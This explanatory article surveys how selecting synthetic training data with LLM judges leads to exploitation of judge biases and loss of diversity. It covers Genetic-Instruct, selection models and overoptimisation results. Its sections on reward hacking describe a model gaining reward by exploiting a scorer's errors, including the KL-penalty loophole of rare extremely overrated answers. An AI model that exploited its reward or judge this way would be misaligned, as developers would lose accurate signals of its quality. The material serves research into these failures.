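# How selecting synthetic training data with an LLM judge leads to exploitation of the judge and loss of diversity

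## How does an LLM judge select synthetic training data?

Synthetic training data is text that a language model writes and developers use to train a language model, sometimes the same one. Its quality varies, so developers keep only some of it. An LLM judge is a language model that makes this choice by scoring or ranking the examples.

Developers generate training data with models mainly to save money. People who can write good programming problems and check the solutions are expensive to hire, while a model can produce millions of problems with solutions. Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024) found in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* that most methods generate a great many samples and then filter out the ones that look poor. Developers can filter some samples mechanically, by running code against tests or comparing a sum with its known answer.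 They use LLM judges where such checks are incomplete or missing, as *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) explains.

The procedure is usually a loop. Developers start with seed examples, a small set that people wrote or checked. They put some of the seeds in a generator model's prompt, and the model writes new examples in the same style. The judge scores each new example, and a selection rule, such as a minimum score, determines which ones are kept. These become training data, seeds for another round of generation, or both. The set of seeds the generator draws from is called the pool, though researchers who borrow from evolutionary search call it a population.

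An LLM judge can compare examples or score them individually. *J-Zero* (2026) prompts its judge to pick the better of two answers to the same question, with no ties allowed. *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis* (2026) keeps a candidate question only if it passes three pass/fail tests and then receives an average score of at least 8 out of 12 from two judges. *DKL* (2026) used Llama 3.1 70B to rate pairs of test questions and answers from 1 to 10, and kept only those rated 10. Even this strict filter removed only about 71% of the pairs that human annotators had marked as ill-formed.

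A judge's rating is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality one wants. Selecting on a proxy makes it a worse guide to what it stands for, an effect known as Goodhart's law. LLM judges have known biases that selection can exploit. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) lists a preference for longer outputs and a sensitivity to the order in which answers appear, and *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) adds a bias towards models similar to the judge. The loop is exploiting its judge when scores rise because of biases or errors like these rather than because the examples are better.

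### Three forms of the loop

How much harm a wrong verdict can do depends on what happens to the example afterwards.

The simplest arrangement is a filter that developers apply once. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, turned ordinary documents into more than a billion pairs of instructions and answers. A small judge model with 3.8 billion parameters rated the pairs from 1 to 5, and those with at least a 4 stayed. On a smaller scale, *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026) used a reviewer model to cut 31,777 question-answer pairs about German law to 23,905, and called the reviewer "strictly subtractive", since it could discard pairs but not write any. A bad pair that slips through such a filter is one bad pair. Nothing grows from it. (The boundary is not perfectly clean: Patel and colleagues had earlier used a judge to pick about 100,000 examples on which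 they retrained their generator, once.)

In an evolving pool, the models stay fixed while the pool of examples changes. Accepted examples go into the prompts the generator uses to write new ones, which changes what it imitates. If the judge wrongly accepts an example, that mistake can therefore affect later examples.

The remaining form retrains the generator on what the judge selected. The three usual kinds of training are supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a given answer to each instruction. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse; direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training, a scorer gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded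 answers more likely. Reward hacking occurs when a model in training exploits the scorer, gaining reward without doing the intended task any better.

An early example of the retrained form is *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023). Its model wrote instructions to fit existing web documents, then went through two rounds of picking the best pairs and training on them. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the model wrote the answers too. It wrote four for each new prompt and scored each one out of five, averaging three scorings. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a pair for DPO, and the retrained model repeated the process. Across three versions of the model, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% to 15.38% to 20.44%, but GPT-4, itself an LLM judge, picked the winners, and mathematics and logical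 reasoning did not improve.

Because the judge in this design is also the model being trained, its standards change with its answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an extreme version, in which the reward for an answer is just the log-probability the model assigns to it, so training shifts probability towards answers the model already favoured. Other designs use more input from outside the model. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), each round selects a small set of questions from a much larger bank, a strong separate labeller answers them, and the next model trains on all the data so far, including the initial verified set.

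The collapse in that title is model collapse, in which models that train repeatedly on model-generated data degrade, losing rare content first. Loops that retrain the model may also use self-play, in which copies of one model supply each other's tasks, answers or verdicts.

### From Self-Instruct to Genetic-Instruct

Evolving pools predate LLM judges. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started from 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. They repeatedly prompted GPT-3 with eight instructions from the pool, six written by humans and two by the model, to generate more. They then used simple rules to select from the output. A new instruction joined the pool only if its word overlap with every existing one was below a threshold, and other rules removed instructions that were too long, too short, or about things the model could not handle, such as images.

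This produced 52,445 instructions. When one of the researchers checked a sample of 200, 92% described a valid task, but only 58% came with an acceptable answer, and 54% were valid in every part. GPT-3 still improved by 33 points on a benchmark of unseen tasks after training on the full set, which suggests that fine-tuning can tolerate a lot of noise. But filtering by length and overlap doesn't check whether answers are correct.

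Evol-Instruct, the method behind *WizardLM* (2023), aimed to make instructions more difficult. A model rewrote each instruction, either to make it harder (for example, by adding a constraint or more reasoning steps) or to produce a rarer one in the same domain. Four rounds expanded 52,000 instructions to 250,000. An "eliminator" removed failed rewrites, mostly using fixed rules. For example, it treated a short response containing the word "sorry" as a sign that the new instruction was too hard for the model. In one test, though, ChatGPT helped decide what entered the pool by judging whether the rewrite added any information to the original.

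In *WizardCoder*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to programming with five kinds of rewriting. After each round, they trained a model on the data so far and tested it on a separate development set, and they stopped evolving the data if performance dropped. In *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a model improve the rewriting prompt too, and kept the version with the lowest failure rate. They defined failure with keyword rules, so they selected the data indirectly, by choosing the prompt that did best on a proxy for quality.

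*Genetic Instruct* (Majumdar, Noroozi and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024) combines Self-Instruct's method of writing new tasks from several examples, which it calls crossover, with WizardCoder's five rewrites, which it calls mutation. An Instructor model writes instructions, a Coder model writes a solution to each, and a Judge model passes or fails each pair. In the main experiment, Mixtral-8x22B filled all three roles, which is a concern because judges are biased towards models like themselves.

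### One instruction through a generation

One of the prompts in *Genetic Instruct* contains a typical interview problem, which is to convert a binary search tree into a circular doubly linked list. A binary search tree is a branching structure that keeps its items in order. In a circular doubly linked list, each item points to both neighbours, and the last item connects to the first. Suppose that this problem is one of the 512 seeds in the starting pool.

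At each step, the program picks mutation or crossover with equal probability. A mutation batch holds 100 instructions and a crossover batch holds 10. Each crossover call shows the Instructor three examples and requests up to 20 new tasks, which yields about 10 distinct instructions. The batch sizes differ so that either operation adds roughly 100 instructions.

Say that the tree problem comes up for mutation. The program chooses one of five rewrites at random:

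- add a constraint, in about ten words;
- replace a common requirement with a rarer one;
- include a wrong solution to mislead the solver;
- require more steps of reasoning;
- tighten the limits on time or memory.

With the first of these, the Instructor might return the same problem plus a ban on recursion. The Coder then writes a Python solution, and a parser checks its syntax. Suppose the solution links all the items correctly but doesn't join the last to the first. The parser still accepts it because the syntax is valid.

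Next the Judge receives the instruction, the code and some worked examples of judging. It is prompted to give a reason in under 30 words and then a yes or no, based on four criteria: the text contains code, the code would run without error given the right libraries and inputs, it "seems to answer the problem", and it is elegant and not overly complicated. Nobody runs the code. Majumdar and colleagues accept that execution would be the ideal test, but explain that it is hard to do in general because dependencies may be missing and solutions may need to fit into a larger codebase.

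This yes-or-no verdict is the method's fitness function, the part of a genetic algorithm that determines which individuals reproduce. Many genetic algorithms use a graded score and give fitter individuals more offspring. Here, every pair that passes has the same chance of being selected later, so all the selection pressure comes from the verdict.

If the Judge misses the missing link, it accepts the pair. The faulty code then becomes training data, and the instruction, which has nothing wrong with it, becomes material for further mutation and crossover. A verdict that is mainly about the code therefore also determines which instructions are used to generate new ones. If the Coder cannot solve a good problem and the Judge detects the failure, the problem is discarded along with the solution. It is not quite clear how soon an accepted instruction can be used to generate others. In the prose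 description it may seed the very next batch, while the pseudo-code draws only on the original seed set.

Twenty copies of the process, called colonies, run in parallel from the same seeds, mainly for speed. When they reach their target size, the program merges them into one generation of about 1.5 million examples, which can seed the next. All the colonies use the same Judge, with the same blind spots, so they don't provide independent assessments of the examples. At the end, another model removes problems that paraphrase the test benchmarks.

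### What the data did for a model

Five generations produced more than 7.5 million coding instructions with solutions. Majumdar and colleagues used them for supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and measured the percentage of problems it solved in four Python benchmarks. They also reimplemented rival methods with the same generator model to make the comparison fair.

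| Training data | Examples | Average | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic-Instruct | 7.5M | 69.7 | 66.5 | 63.4 | 79.9 | 69.1 |
| Genetic-Instruct | 4M | 68.0 | 65.9 | 62.8 | 76.5 | 66.9 |
| Self-Instruct | 4M | 66.8 | 64.6 | 61.0 | 74.9 | 66.7 |
| WizardCoder | 4M | 65.7 | 65.9 | 61.6 | 72.8 | 62.4 |
| Meta's own instruction tuning | n/a | 65.9 | 66.5 | 61.6 | 73.0 | 62.7 |

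These benchmarks run the code against test cases, so the measured improvement doesn't depend on the Judge's opinion of the code. The untuned model averaged about 45%, so reaching nearly 70% is a large gain. The lead over other methods is much smaller when comparing datasets of equal size. At 4 million examples, the difference between Genetic-Instruct and Self-Instruct on HumanEval is about two of its 164 problems. Accuracy began to level off beyond roughly 6 million examples.

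The Judge's contribution is harder to determine because none of the experiments removes it. They vary the operations and the generator model, but the same model always did both the generating and the judging, so changing the generator also changed the Judge. Crossover alone scores the same as Self-Instruct on every benchmark, so the comparison with Self-Instruct apparently measures the value of adding mutation. Majumdar and colleagues also do not report how often the Judge accepted wrong code or how varied the pool was after five generations.

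More recent work relies more heavily on the judge. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta, 2026) creates each example in a loop. A challenger model writes a question about a computer science paper, a weak and a strong model try to answer it, and a judge marks their answers. The question is accepted only if the strong model averages at least 0.65, the weak model averages under 0.5, and the gap between them is at least 0.2. Otherwise the challenger tries again using the judge's feedback. Accepted questions took 6.59 rounds on average.

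Reinforcement learning on these questions raised the weak model's score from 0.366 to 0.632 on a test set of the same kind, compared with 0.500 for questions from ordinary prompting. One model, Kimi-K2.6, wrote the questions, judged them, supplied the rewards and marked the final test, so this result alone is weak evidence. A parallel experiment on legal questions is more convincing because GPT-5 re-marked the final answers, and the data from the loop still gave a higher score, 0.441 compared with 0.377.

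### Exploitation without lost variety, and the reverse

Exploitation of the judge and loss of diversity can occur together, but either can occur without the other. Suppose a pool of coding problems is split equally among ten topics, and the judge approves any solution with tidy comments and short functions. If wrong but tidy solutions pass at the same rate in every topic, the share of correct code falls over the generations, while the ten topics remain equally common.

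Selection can reduce diversity even when the judge never makes a mistake. Suppose the Coder solves 90% of problems about text strings and 30% of problems about graphs, and the judge rejects only the failures. Suppose also that each new problem keeps its parent's topic and each generation replaces the last. If the pool starts with equal numbers of each topic, string problems outnumber graph problems by three to one after one generation, nine to one after two, and 243 to one after five. An audit of correctness would not detect this loss, because every solution in the pool is correct.

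## Why does choosing by a judge's score favour the judge's mistakes?

Suppose a judge overrates examples as often as it underrates them. Its scores are right on average, but a developer who keeps only the top tenth will keep mostly overrated examples, because an underrated one has to be much better to score that high. The harm depends on what causes the errors. Random errors don't carry over from one example to the next, but an error caused by something in the text, such as a confident tone, recurs whenever the generator copies that feature.

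### What judges reward besides quality

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, had LLM judges compare chatbots' answers with those of a baseline model. Each judge gave an overall verdict and separate verdicts on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. The four judges, which developers have since replaced, ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Averaged across them, the correlation with a chatbot's overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. The style score may partly reflect the judge's general verdict on an answer, since the same judge produced all the scores together.

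Their second test avoids that problem by changing the answers themselves. Adding one important factual error to every answer lowered the overall score by 13%. Compressing the answers as far as possible, with instructions to keep every factual claim, lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. For training data, these penalties are in the wrong order, because a curt correct answer is a better example than a pleasant wrong one. Some difference is reasonable, since a factual error may take up only one sentence of a long answer while sarcasm runs through all of it.

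Judges' bias towards longer answers may have weakened since 2023. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and found a length bias below 0.011 in every one, about a tenth of the size of effects reported in 2023. However, it used only one rubric and one way of varying length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on answers lengthened with filler. Three favoured the longer versions, by 0.24 to 0.44 on its scale, while GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04) and Claude leaned towards the shorter ones (−0.12). A developer therefore can't know whether a judge has a length bias, or in which direction, without testing it.

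A related bias favours answers that contain more information, whether or not it is correct. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied judges that compare answers about images. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and the judges' accuracy was above 65%. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the more informative answer was wrong in half the pairs, accuracy fell to just above chance. These results are close to those of a judge that ignored the image and always picked the more informative answer, which would score 68% on the original data and 50% on the rebalanced data.

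Judges also tend to favour their own answers, but researchers disagree about how much of this is bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared each judge's ranking of its own answers to medical questions with outside judges' rankings of the same answers. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did, and favoured answers from its model family by about the same amount. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding names offers little protection. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in all the image-and-text judges it tested, and favouritism in nine of the 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models.

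*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for much of judges' apparent preference for their own answers. A judge that has answered a question wrongly may be unable to tell right from wrong on it, and so may vote for any wrong answer. The researchers compared judges' votes for their own wrong answers with their votes for other models' wrong answers to the same questions. Across 16 models and nine datasets, this uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference they measured. A model that both writes and judges training data still lets its own wrong answers through because it can't tell that they are wrong, and whether it recognises them as its own makes little difference.

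### Tastes that pass through training data

A judge can favour text it did not write if the model that wrote it was trained on the output of a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate small "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against each other.

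The preference leakage score compares the win rates that two judges give the same student. If a judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the first judge's figure is 20% above the 50% average. The score is the mean of this excess over the two judges. With Mistral 7B students, it was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Larger Qwen students showed the same pattern. Leakage is therefore not universal, and because both high scores involve Gemini, three judges are too few to tell how common it is.

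Leakage was lower when the judge was less closely related to the model that wrote the data. It was 19% to 22% when that model was itself a student of the judge, 8.9% when the two came from the same series, and 2.8% when they shared only a family. Leakage also depended on the training method. It was 23.6% with supervised fine-tuning on text the large models had written, but 5.2% when the large models only chose the better of two sampled answers and the students trained on those choices with DPO. Choosing examples seems to pass on much less of a model's preferences than writing them does, at least in a single round.

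Much of what leaks is surface style. When Li and colleagues had another model paraphrase the answers to neutralise their style, leakage between the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges identified their own students' answers at a rate close to chance, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy. So a judge may reward the traces of a related model without being able to recognise them when asked.

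A model's preference for its own writing also appears outside judging. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) had models answer questions using web pages placed in the prompt and cite the ones they used, a set-up called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They then replaced one page with an article the same model had written from one of its earlier answers. GPT-5.2 Chat cited its own articles 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for human-written ones. GPT-5.2 also rated those articles as more direct and relevant, but self-authorship still added about 26 percentage points to the citation rate after controlling for eight quality ratings.

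Citing a page is different from judging it. Each article also repeated an answer the model had already given, so the model may have favoured the answer rather than the writing. But a generator in an evolving pool is in a similar position, because its prompts contain its own earlier output.

One possible cause of these biases is familiarity. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a given model, so text the model could easily have written has low perplexity. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges gave low-perplexity answers too much credit, whether or not they had written them. Later results suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compared answers in different languages, the correlation between perplexity and a judge's preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, and a preference for English remained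 when perplexity was equal. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that even among the answers most familiar to each judge, judges favoured their own. This preference was strong on coding tasks and barely detectable on medical ones.

### Score = quality + error

The effect of selection is easiest to see in a simple model. Write each example's score as

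score = quality + error

and assume that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero. Suppose that both have a standard deviation, or spread, of 1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the score has a variance of 2 and a spread of √2, about 1.41.

In any normal distribution, the top 10% averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. (This is the height of the standard curve at the cut-off, 0.1755, divided by the share kept, 0.1.) The kept examples therefore score 1.755 × 1.41 = 2.48 above average. The gain divides between quality and error in proportion to their variances, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove. Here the variances are equal, so each rises by 1.24. The general formula is

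gain in quality = 1.755 × (variance of quality) ÷ (spread of the score).

If the standard deviation of the judge's error is twice that of quality, the error has four times the variance and accounts for four fifths of the gain in score. The table shows the effect of keeping the top 10% in four cases.

| Spread of quality | Spread of error | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Gain in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
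| 1 | 0 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.92 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.79 | 0.07 | 1.72 |

The worse judge in the third row produces a larger rise in the score than the perfect judge in the first, but less than half the improvement in quality. A big jump in judge scores after filtering therefore doesn't show that the filter works well. The correlation between the judge's scores and independent ratings of quality is a better guide. When quality has a spread of 1, the gain in quality is 1.755 times that correlation. The correlation is 0.71 in the second row and 0.45 in the third.

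Stricter selection does not change how the gain in score divides between quality and error. The top 1% of examples score an average of 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so if quality and error have equal spreads, each rises by 1.88 of its own standard deviations. Under these assumptions, average quality never falls, however strict the cut. If selection makes examples worse, the cause must be something this simple model leaves out.

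### What the next generation inherits

In an evolving pool, the gains among selected examples matter only if new examples inherit them. The judge's error can be split into noise, which would differ if the judge scored the same example again, and taste, which depends on a trait of the text. New examples can inherit the trait but not the noise. Averaging several scorings, as Yuan and colleagues did in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, reduces noise but leaves taste intact, so selection gets better at finding both good examples and examples that suit the judge's taste.

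Animal breeders predict the change in the next generation by multiplying the parents' advantage by its heritability, the fraction that offspring inherit. The same calculation works for synthetic examples generated from selected ones. Suppose quality and an exploitable trait each have a spread of 1, there is no noise, and new variation restores those spreads every generation. Suppose new examples inherit 30% of the advantage in quality and 90% of the advantage in the trait. The selected parents are 1.24 above average in both, but their offspring are 0.37 above average in quality and 1.12 in the trait. After five generations, the pool has gained 1.9 in quality and 5.6 in the trait.

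The percentages are invented, but there is reason to expect such a difference, because a generator can copy an example's tone and layout into a new example more easily than its correctness. A new problem needs a new solution. The classifier that told the students apart shows that style survives supervised fine-tuning. The evidence for inheritance through prompts is more mixed. When Li and colleagues put four examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them, leakage was −2.7%, so they found no favouritism. They tested only one step, with no selection over generations, but the result suggests that a preference may spread more slowly in an evolving pool than in a loop that retrains the generator.

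Quality also has a ceiling. A correct solution can't become more correct, but its comments can become longer and its tone more assured almost without limit. As more examples approach the ceiling, they differ less in quality, as in the last row of the table. Quality has a spread of 0.2 there, and selection improves it by only 0.07. The trait gains 1.72, more than it did when quality varied widely, even though selection is no stricter. This is because the trait has more influence on which examples are selected when quality varies less.

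The trait may also reduce quality. Suppose each unit of padding adds 1 to the judge's error but lowers quality by 0.5, so the score still rises by 0.5. Suppose also that quality apart from padding has a spread of 1 at first. Keeping the top 10% then raises average quality by 1.18, because differences in score still mostly reflect real differences in quality. The benefit shrinks as the rest of quality nears its ceiling and varies less. Once its spread falls below 0.5, selection makes the examples worse. When only the padding still varies, each round of selection raises the average score by 0.88 and lowers average quality by the same amount.

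A developer watching the score would see steady improvement throughout, and one who checked quality after the first round or two would find that it really had improved. The early success says little about later rounds. (A pass/fail judge puts some limit on this, because it stops exerting pressure once every example passes.)

### Rare, very large errors

The examples so far have assumed normally distributed errors, so extreme errors have been very rare. Suppose instead that the judge scores quality exactly, except that it adds 20 points to any example containing a certain phrase, which one example in 1,000 contains by chance. Quality has a spread of 1. If a developer keeps the top 10%, only one in 100 of the kept examples contains the phrase, and their average quality is 1.74. Keeping the top 1% raises the average to 2.43. But the top 0.1% consists entirely of examples with the phrase, and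 their average quality is 0, the same as with no selection.

A loop can reach the same result with a less strict cut. Suppose it keeps the top 10% of each generation, and every new example inherits the phrase from its parent. The phrase's share of the pool rises from 0.1% to 1%, then 10% and 100%. The third round removes all the examples without the phrase, along with any gains in quality they had made.

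Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as that value rises. If a score is the sum of quality and a heavy-tailed error, a very high score most likely comes from a very large error and ordinary quality. The proof assumes that examples are selected when their score exceeds a threshold, that error and quality are independent, and that quality has a sufficiently lighter tail than error. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the selected examples returns to the average before selection. If the error's tail instead falls off faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected examples rises without limit.

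The problem also affects reinforcement learning. Developers often try to prevent reward hacking by penalising KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the original model's. Kwa and colleagues show that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward with a KL divergence close to zero by producing an extremely overrated answer on rare occasions. A small divergence therefore doesn't guarantee good answers.

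They also tested whether real errors look like this by examining the scores of two open reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, and an automated search for text with extreme scores found none large enough to matter. However, these models were small and their scores were unbounded, whereas LLM judges usually rate on a short scale.

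A judge that rates from 1 to 10 can't make a 20-point error, so the strict form of the catastrophe can't happen, but a milder form can. Suppose the phrase appears in one example in 1,000 and always earns a 10, while only one ordinary example in 10,000 does. Then about ten of every eleven examples rated 10 will contain the phrase.

### How reward models behaved under pressure

The best measurements of how quality changes as selection increases come from reward models. Gao and colleagues ran experiments in 2022 whose design is still the standard. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers. Then they selected answers with a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

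They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The other method was reinforcement learning with the proxy's score as the reward. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score continued to rise. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed these curves:

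- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial improvement and β the damage that builds up later. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they allowed more selection before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Choosing the best of ten answers corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 1.4, while the experiments went up to 10. One round of such filtering is therefore mild by this standard, and repeated selection is more concerning.

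The later fall in the gold score matters most, because the model score = quality + error, with independent normal errors, can't produce one. Gao and colleagues attribute the α term's shortfall, the gap between the early rise in the proxy score and the smaller early rise in the gold score, to this kind of ordinary noise. They attribute most of the later fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may give longer answers higher scores far beyond the point where length helps. They also calculated that retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons during the process should reduce the later damage but not the early shortfall, assuming that α and β stay the same in each round.

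More recent work has kept the general shape and added detail. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, note that later researchers found the same rise and fall in DPO, which has no separate reward model. Their own contribution concerns the amount of data, for which the 2022 experiments found no clean law. They derive a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as

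√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. Additional selection is useful only up to a K of about log M, and beyond that it risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The returns to data are also very slow. If log M is the limiting term, 500 times as many comparisons allow only about 40% more gain.

They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, choosing from as many as 8,192 answers. The square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score when the comparisons were free of noise. For the smallest proxy, however, plain log M explained almost as much (99.0% compared with 99.2%), so the slow growth is better established than the square root. An LLM judge that a developer only prompts has no obvious M, so the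 formula can't give its safe limit, but the information in the judge's scores still limits how much selection they can support.

### When errors depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues point out a tension between the earlier curves and their own results, which imply that the gold score should not have fallen if reward models' errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. They think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, and that features earning undeserved reward also make answers worse.

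Selection lowers average quality when the correlation between quality and the judge's error is below −(spread of quality ÷ spread of error). If the error has twice the spread of quality, the threshold is −0.5. In that case, with a correlation of −0.6, keeping the top 10% by score raises the average score by 2.83 and lowers average quality by 0.22. If the spreads are equal, the threshold is −1, so average quality can't fall. This is a good reason to prefer a judge with small errors, even if they are not random.

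A judge can fail even if its errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge scores very good and very bad examples exactly, but its errors on mediocre examples, those within 1 of the mean, have a standard deviation of 2. About one example in 200 is mediocre and scores above 5, while only about one in 3.5 million has a true quality above 5. A developer who keeps only examples scoring above 5 will therefore get almost entirely mediocre ones, and raising the threshold does not help. The same could happen with an LLM judge if excellent and terrible answers were easy to identify but plausible, middling ones were not.

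Dependence can also develop during selection. The judges of image answers were fairly accurate when the more informative answer was usually right. A loop that selects for informativeness would encourage informative wrong answers, and the judges would become less accurate as these became more common. Accuracy measured before the loop started could then be badly out of date after a few generations, even though the judges had not changed.

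Not all dependence is harmful. If careful solutions also tend to be neatly presented, selecting with a judge that rewards neatness will also raise correctness, as long as the two remain correlated. Dependence is more worrying when the generator and judge have the same gaps in knowledge, as when one model fills both roles. The judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, may then be highest on the questions the generator most often gets wrong.

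## Why does selection reduce diversity even when the judge is right?

A judge scores examples one at a time, but diversity is a property of the whole set, so the scores don't change when one kind of example becomes rare. If one kind is slightly better than the others, the judge favours it in every round, and its small advantage compounds.

### Retraining on the judge's picks

Image services such as Midjourney offer a user four pictures for each prompt. The user enlarges a favourite, and the favourites end up in public datasets that developers use to train later models. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, turned this into a mathematical model. Each round has three steps:

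1. The generator produces K examples independently.
2. A judge picks one of them, with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the example's reward.
3. After many such picks, the developer trains the next generator on the picked examples alone.

Here exp(r) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power r, so an example whose reward is 1 higher than a rival's in the same group is about 2.7 times as likely to win. The reward can stand for any preference, but suppose it is the example's true quality, so the judge has no biases to exploit.

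Suppose also that the new generator reproduces the mix of picked examples exactly. The share of example x among the picks is then

K × (old share of x) × average of [exp(r(x)) ÷ (exp(r(x)) + the sum of exp(r) over the K − 1 rivals)].

The K at the front is there because x could appear in any of the K places. When K is large, the sum in the denominator is close to K times the average of exp(r) across the pool. The two Ks cancel, leaving

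new share = old share × exp(r) ÷ (average of exp(r) across the pool).

Each round multiplies each example's share by exp(r), then rescales the shares to add up to 1. After t rounds, an example's share is proportional to its starting share times exp(t × r). The earlier string and graph problems follow the same rule, with pass rates in place of exp(r).

Ferbach and colleagues point out that this is also the optimal solution in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Running t rounds of selection and retraining gives the same result as a penalty with weight 1/t. Ten mild rounds therefore have the same effect as one strong optimisation with a penalty weight of 0.1, even though no step explicitly maximises anything.

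### Four types over twenty rounds

Suppose a pool contains four equally common types of problem, with rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0. All four are valid and useful for training, and the judge is right about which are better. The table is calculated from the large-K formula. Its last column gives the effective number of types, which is the exponential of the entropy of the shares. This number is 4 when the four types are equally common and close to 1 when one type dominates.

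| Rounds | Reward 1.0 | Reward 0.8 | Reward 0.5 | Reward 0 | Average reward | Effective number of types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.58 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 36% | 29% | 22% | 13% | 0.70 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 69% | 25% | 6% | 0.5% | 0.92 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 88% | 12% | 0.6% | 0.004% | 0.97 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 98% | 2% | 0.004% | under 0.001% | 1.00 | 1.1 |

Quality improves mostly in the early rounds, but diversity keeps falling. The first five rounds raise the average reward by 0.34. The next five raise it by 0.06 and reduce the effective number of types from 2.2 to 1.5.

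The second-best type is nearly as good as the best, and its share grows at first. But a type's share grows only while its exp(r) is above the pool's average, and that average keeps rising. The second-best type's share peaks at about 31% after two rounds and then falls, so an early audit would not reveal the later decline.

In the formula, no type's share ever reaches zero, but real pools are finite. A share of 0.004% in a pool of 10,000 examples is less than one example, so a type can disappear. Once its last example is gone, the loop has no examples of it to copy.

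Smaller groups slow the process down. If the judge compares only two examples at a time, the shares after one round are 30%, 28%, 24% and 18%, roughly half the change that large groups produce. With groups of four, as on Midjourney, the change is about three quarters as fast as with large groups when the differences in reward are small.

### Selection uses up the differences it works on

Ferbach and colleagues prove that, in each round,

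gain in average exp(r) ≥ (K − 1)/K × (variance of exp(r)) ÷ exp(r*),

where r* is the highest reward present at the start. In other words, the more the examples differ in reward, the more the next round improves them. In the example above, with large K, the formula guarantees a gain of 0.15 in the first round, and the actual gain is 0.22. By the eleventh round, the actual gain is only 0.012.

The same inequality implies that the variance must shrink to zero as the loop improves, so the rewards become uniform. The average of exp(r) can never exceed exp(r*), so the total gain is limited. If the variance stayed above some fixed level, the average would rise by at least a fixed amount each round and eventually pass that limit.

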